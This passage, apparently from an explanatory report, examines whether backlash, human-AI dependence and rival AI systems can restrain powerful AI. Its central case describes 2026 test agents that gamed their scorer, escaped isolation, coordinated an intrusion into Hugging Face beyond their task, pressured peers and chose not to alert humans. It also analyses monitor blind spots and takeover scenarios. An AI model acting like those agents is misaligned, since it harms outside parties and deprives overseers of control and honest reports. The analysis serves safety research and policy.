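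A backlash can also be misdirected, as Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good. People react to what frightens them, which may not be the greatest danger. AI has already provoked some backlash, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

For backlash to restrain AI agents, people must notice a failure while they can still do something about it. Carlsmith describes several ways this restraint could break down. Capabilities might advance so quickly that little time passes between the first warning and a disaster. Developers might correct the behaviour that caused the outcry without correcting the objectives behind it. An agent might also behave well for years after its release because it would gain nothing by misbehaving sooner, and by the time it did misbehave, many more systems might be hard to switch off.

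### When dependence stops protecting people

Mohseni mainly examines the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners *mutualism*. In his model, people and AI systems divide a fixed amount of resources, such as land and energy. The AI systems' "preferences" summarize what they reliably do, and he makes no claim about what they feel.

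The AI's *independence* is the share of its full output that it could produce without people. If its independence is 60%, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare will leave people at most 40% of the resources, because it would do better alone if it gave up more.

The share of resources people need to stay as well off as they were before AI depends on how productive those resources become. People had all the resources before AI, so if AI makes the resources they keep four times as productive, they need only a quarter of the original total.

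| AI's independence | Most it would leave to people | Enough if people need 25%? | Enough if people need 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | No | No |
| 100% | Nothing | No | No |

In this calculation, an AI that is indifferent to people has a reason to share with them only if it needs them, however capable it is. Progress can protect people for a while by reducing the resources needed to satisfy them, but in the model it cannot protect them from an indifferent AI that is completely independent of them.

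An agreement that could benefit both people and an AI may still leave people worse off than before AI, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they started with even without a war, since an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials. If the AI had a strong enough bargaining position, it would offer just enough to keep people doing the work it needed.

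People also have leverage if they can impose costs on the AI. If they could destroy 30% of a fully independent AI's output, it might leave them the 25% they need rather than lose the 30%. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, they could destroy only 3% of it. Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement based on such threats as mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

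#### Whose cooperation counts

Mohseni also finds that an AI's dependence on people does not protect all of them. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere can bargain for more.

The need for chips might restrain AI agents, and some researchers have proposed governing AI by controlling the supply of computing power. But in selectorate theory, an AI that depended on a few chip factories would have a very small winning coalition. It could keep the factory owners loyal with private goods and ignore everyone else. The public would then have to rely on those owners, much as citizens of an oil state rely on the people who control the wells.

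#### How far to trust the model

The model's central assumption is that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Mohseni gives reasons to expect this, such as the possibility that AI could do all human work and robots could make and install chips, but he does not derive it. If new kinds of work keep appearing that only people can do, or that people prefer a human to do, AI could continue to depend on people.

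Economists sometimes argue that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*, which means that even a worse worker is worth employing if the better one is busy with something more valuable. Mohseni replies that people must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

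An independent AI might also leave people alone. If it could achieve its goals without using anything people had, they would lose nothing when it stopped cooperating with them. Mohseni accepts this, and his more pessimistic conclusion applies only to an AI that always has a use for more resources.

Once people have no leverage, their welfare depends on how much weight the AI gives it compared with its own objective. If people need a quarter of the resources, the weight on human welfare in Mohseni's formula must be at least 28% when the AI's capability is 1, 80% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 100. The percentages depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 100% if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's. The required weight would stop rising if AI made people's resources more productive at the same rate as its own capability grew.

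The same analysis applies to a human ruler with obedient machines. If AI remains a tool, the public bargains with whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much weight that person gives to everyone else's interests. Laws could protect the public from a human ruler or from powerful AI agents, but only if someone can still enforce them. If AI systems enforce the laws, people again depend on how those systems treat them.

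Promises are also hard to rely on when one side is growing stronger. An AI, or a ruler equipped with one, may agree to generous terms while still needing people and break those terms later. Mohseni therefore recommends creating binding commitments while people can still halt the development of more independent systems. He also proposes monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and electricity, since tests of a model's abilities will not measure this.

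## Whether many separate AI systems keep one another in check

Rivals may restrain power-holders who don't need popular support. A newspaper can expose a minister, a court can overrule one, and a competitor can take customers from a company that cheats. Some people hope that AI systems will restrain one another in the same way. If many systems with different owners share power, a system with divergent goals will have to get past the others.

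One AI system can keep another in check only if it can see what the other is doing, has a reason to object, and can either stop the other system or tell someone who can. If a system notices wrongdoing but gains by keeping quiet, its silence helps the wrongdoing continue.

### The case for rival AI systems

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, calls this mutual restraint *reciprocal accountability*. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that people keep the powerful honest by watching them in return. He applied the idea to AI in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 article in Wired. Just as someone attacked by a clever lawyer hires their own, Brin thinks people will need AI systems to protect them from other AI systems. He wants the systems to compete and to be rewarded for exposing one another's misdeeds.

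Separate AI systems can keep one another in check only if others can tell them apart and hold them responsible. Brin proposes that each system register a lasting identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that people and other systems can refuse to deal with any that lacks one. Having a lasting identity would also give each system a reputation to lose.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, focuses on preventing AI systems from colluding. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people could safely use even very capable systems by giving them narrow tasks and having them check each other. One system might propose a design while others earn rewards for finding faults in it. Collusion becomes harder when the systems differ in their training and knowledge, can't communicate freely, and don't remember earlier rounds.

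If a design contains a hidden flaw and each of ten reviewers has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the reviewers are instead copies of one model that always react alike, that chance is 80%. Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they differ from the existing ones.

Brin's and Drexler's conditions conflict. A reputation requires a lasting identity and a shared history, but these also make it easier for systems to reward each other's silence. Brin relies on rivalry to prevent this, while Drexler relies on a designer who controls what the systems know and whom they can contact.

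### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at the AI safety organisation METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another such organisation.

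The AI attack on Hugging Face began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. However, their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

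#### How the agents treated each other

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. Agents that acted as recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them. Unlike Drexler's reviewers, these agents had no incentive to expose one another. OpenAI had also trained them to work with other agents in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour.

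The agents did restrain one another. They claimed ownership of parts of the work, asked others to wait, vetoed plans, and developed a way to sign messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. This mostly protected the joint project from mistakes and only occasionally benefited outsiders. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another agent, which had made two of the discoveries behind the break-in, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person.

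Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another held back from a particularly disruptive step but continued with the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although many had noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

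Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that at least one did so would have been more than 99.9%. Either the real chance for each agent was far lower or the agents' decisions were far from independent, and both are likely for agents built on almost the same model. Giving the agents an obvious way to report problems might have changed this, but nobody has tested that on them.

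### Who noticed

The chronology in OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings before the attack. Its staff knew in June that agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how much this mattered.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI traced suspicious network activity to agents taking an earlier ExploitGym test | The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
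| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system | It took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intruders | It locked them out, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made the incident public on 21 July |

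KQED reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

This is good evidence for one part of the hope, because an organisation with its own systems and its own reasons to protect them caught what the developer had missed. But Hugging Face had a strong reason to look because it was the victim, and it would have had no similar reason to investigate an attack on someone else. It also acted only after the agents had got in. Most of the agents coordinating the attack had stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control ended their runs, so Hugging Face did not face them at full strength for long.

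### The limits of this test

All the agents came from one developer, OpenAI. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. They had similar tasks, all imagined the scorer as their opponent, and had no owners with competing interests. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how an agent from Anthropic would respond to an attack by an agent from OpenAI.

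The incident is much stronger evidence about Drexler's conditions. OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from communicating, but they found a way. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents built on a different unreleased model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an internal system. A safety argument that relies on isolation has to show that the isolation holds against the systems being isolated.

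The inquiry itself depended on one AI system checking others. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they thought a human reviewer with enough time would have made fewer such errors. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

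Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the inquiry was too narrow and not truly independent. It focused on one week, the investigators could not question the main model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions. An outside inspector who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient, which weakens mutual accountability among people too.

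METR has documented dozens of other similar incidents across all the major AI companies, not only OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If systems from different developers all tend to cheat on hard tasks, separate ownership does not guarantee that one will object when another cheats.

### What the authorities did

OpenAI shut down the research model and closely related models in late July, then paused training for the longer periods described earlier. Several states jointly wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) then announced a subpoena in an investigation of the company's safeguards.

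California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community, and wants a court to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

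OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but if every lab shares the problem, their systems may all fail to report it, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems will police each other. The warnings of June and early July will probably matter to the argument about foreseeability, but they do not settle it. OpenAI let the test continue in June, but in July it blocked the weaknesses it had found and then resumed testing, and the agents got out through a different, previously unknown weakness.

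### Rivals that learn not to compete

Markets provide a better test of systems with separate owners. A shop that charges too much normally loses customers to a cheaper rival, so the rival protects the public without meaning to. Economists have studied whether this protection still works when software sets the prices.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated firms whose prices were set by simple learning algorithms. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, received every firm's price from the previous round, and learned by trial and error which choices earned most over time. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not send messages.

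With two firms, profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. For example, a firm that would earn 100 under competition and 200 in a cartel would have earned about 185. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. More rivals therefore helped customers, but profits stayed well above the competitive level.

The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to high prices. The algorithms kept each other in check by penalizing price cuts, so customers paid more.

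#### Whether this is really collusion

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so a company that changed its prices once a day would need centuries. Training in a simulation could shorten the wait, but only if the simulated rivals resembled the real ones.

Other economists doubt that the algorithms had learned to cooperate. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute high prices in their own simulations to algorithms that explored too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that algorithms kept prices high when they learned only from the price they had charged. Prices were much closer to competitive levels when the algorithms also worked out what other prices would have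 earned.

Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from punishment or from poor exploration. The cause still matters to regulators, because better software might fix poor exploration but could make deliberate punishment more effective.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both adopted pricing software, but did not rise when only one did. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

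#### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the copies to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion.

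The models' prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Prices were lower when the instructions included a statement that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales. Under the other wording, the models' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. An innocent-looking phrase in a company's instructions could therefore raise prices across a market, and its managers might never know.

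This market was far simpler than a real one, and the two firms used the same model. The owners would also have been pleased with the profits, so the systems were not working against them. But the results show that systems with separate owners can settle into a pattern that harms outsiders without exchanging messages. Drexler's limits on communication would not have prevented this, though removing the systems' memory of earlier rounds should have made it much harder.

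### When the rivals use the same supplier

Competing companies may rent their AI from the same developer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models. If a thousand firms used AI to check one another's work, most of those checks might therefore rely on models from the same three developers and not be independent.

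A shared supplier can make competitors fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Competition between airlines did not help their passengers, because so many airlines had bought the same security software.

Separate AI systems are weaker checks on one another when they share blind spots. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss about 5% of dangerous actions, fifty times as many. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring that figure below 5%.

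Buying from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, random mistakes would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern continues, the best available reviewers will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as the system they review.

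### Obedient systems and an outcome nobody wants

Checks between AI systems are usually meant to catch one that disobeys. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that people could lose control even if every system obeyed its owner. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and then the rest of their work, and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Those that keep people involved are slower and lose business. Each company does what its owners ask, but together they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people try to intervene, no company can stop the process alone, because others would take over its work.

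The argument rests on a familiar problem in economics. Suppose ten companies each have an AI system that could take a step that gains its owner 4 but loses each of the ten owners, including its own, 1. The step leaves its owner better off by 3, so an obedient system recommends it. If all ten take it, each owner gains 4 and loses 10. No system has malfunctioned or deceived anyone, so a rival system checking for disobedience would find none.

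Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that truly helpful systems would warn their owners where things were heading and help them negotiate a way out. The objection is strong against the end of the story, since the owners need water as much as anyone, but weaker against the early stages, when each step does only slight damage and any company could profit by staying outside an agreement. AI companies say they want common rules but have not yet agreed on them, though better advice might make agreement easier.

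*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as happens in Critch's story. One group may also keep control while another loses it, so shareholders could be satisfied for years after their neighbours had reason to object.

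### More checks, but also more chances of a mistake

Adding developers creates more potential watchdogs, but also more organisations that might release something dangerous. In the race models, more competitors usually also means more pressure to cut back on safety. Even without that pressure, whether adding developers lowers the overall risk depends on how good the watchdogs are.

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, and each rival may notice and stop that system. The table gives the expected number of dangerous systems that nobody stops. In the last column, a fifth of dangerous systems are ones no rival can stop, and each rival has a 50% chance of stopping each of the rest.

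| Developers | Each rival has a 50% chance of stopping it | Each rival has a 10% chance | 50% chance, but a fifth of dangers are unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Spreading power among rivals makes everyone much safer if they are alert and independent, but if they are weak, the danger nearly quadruples before there are enough of them to begin making up for how poorly each one keeps watch. If there are some dangers that no one can stop, every developer beyond the first few makes things worse. An AI system that designs a fast-spreading weapon might be a danger of this kind, while one that slowly embezzles money probably isn't.

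### The argument for concentrating power

Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that spreading out the most powerful AI would be more dangerous than leaving it with one person or a small group. If many people had systems able to invent weapons or build still stronger AI, one malicious owner could cause a disaster. Defenders would need a defense against every new weapon. Preventing anyone from building such weapons would require monitoring every large computer and factory, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading out AI was meant to avoid.

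The argument also holds that many of history's worst rulers were cruel because they feared rivals, needed other people's labour or land, or acted on bad information from frightened advisers. On this view, a ruler with secure power and an honest, obedient superintelligent AI would have none of these problems. The ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and would have centuries in which to become wiser. One writer on this side of the debate estimates the chance of a very bad outcome at between 1% and 10%, but would still prefer to slow AI development down.

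The point about weapons is serious, and nobody has shown that defence will keep up. The point about rulers has much weaker support, because no one has ever held such power. Fear and greed explain many atrocities, but some rulers also acted on convictions they didn't want to examine. The argument's supporters acknowledge that the struggle to become the sole ruler would favour ruthless people. They expect security to improve such a person later, but if it didn't, nobody else could correct the mistake. Forethought's worry about coups also applies, because a plan to put one trustworthy person in charge would give everyone else who wanted the position a reason to seize it first.

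The argument also assumes that the AI obeys the ruler. If its goals diverge from the ruler's, concentration removes every other system and institution that might have noticed. METR has expressed doubts about Anthropic's methods, and OpenAI went a week without knowing what its own agents had done. Both cases suggest that the leading developers could not yet give a ruler much assurance that an AI would obey.

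Dividing the power to build advanced AI is also different from dividing the power to inspect and stop it. To detect the break-in and report it, Hugging Face needed its own records and the freedom to publish what it found, not a more capable model than OpenAI's. A country could allow only a few developers to build the most dangerous systems while giving courts, auditors, customers and other companies the right to examine them. This would avoid some of the risk in the table's last column, where every additional watchdog is also another developer. The inspectors would still have to be independent of the developers and of the AI systems they were inspecting. METR and Redwood's investigators were only partly independent, because they worked on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's model.
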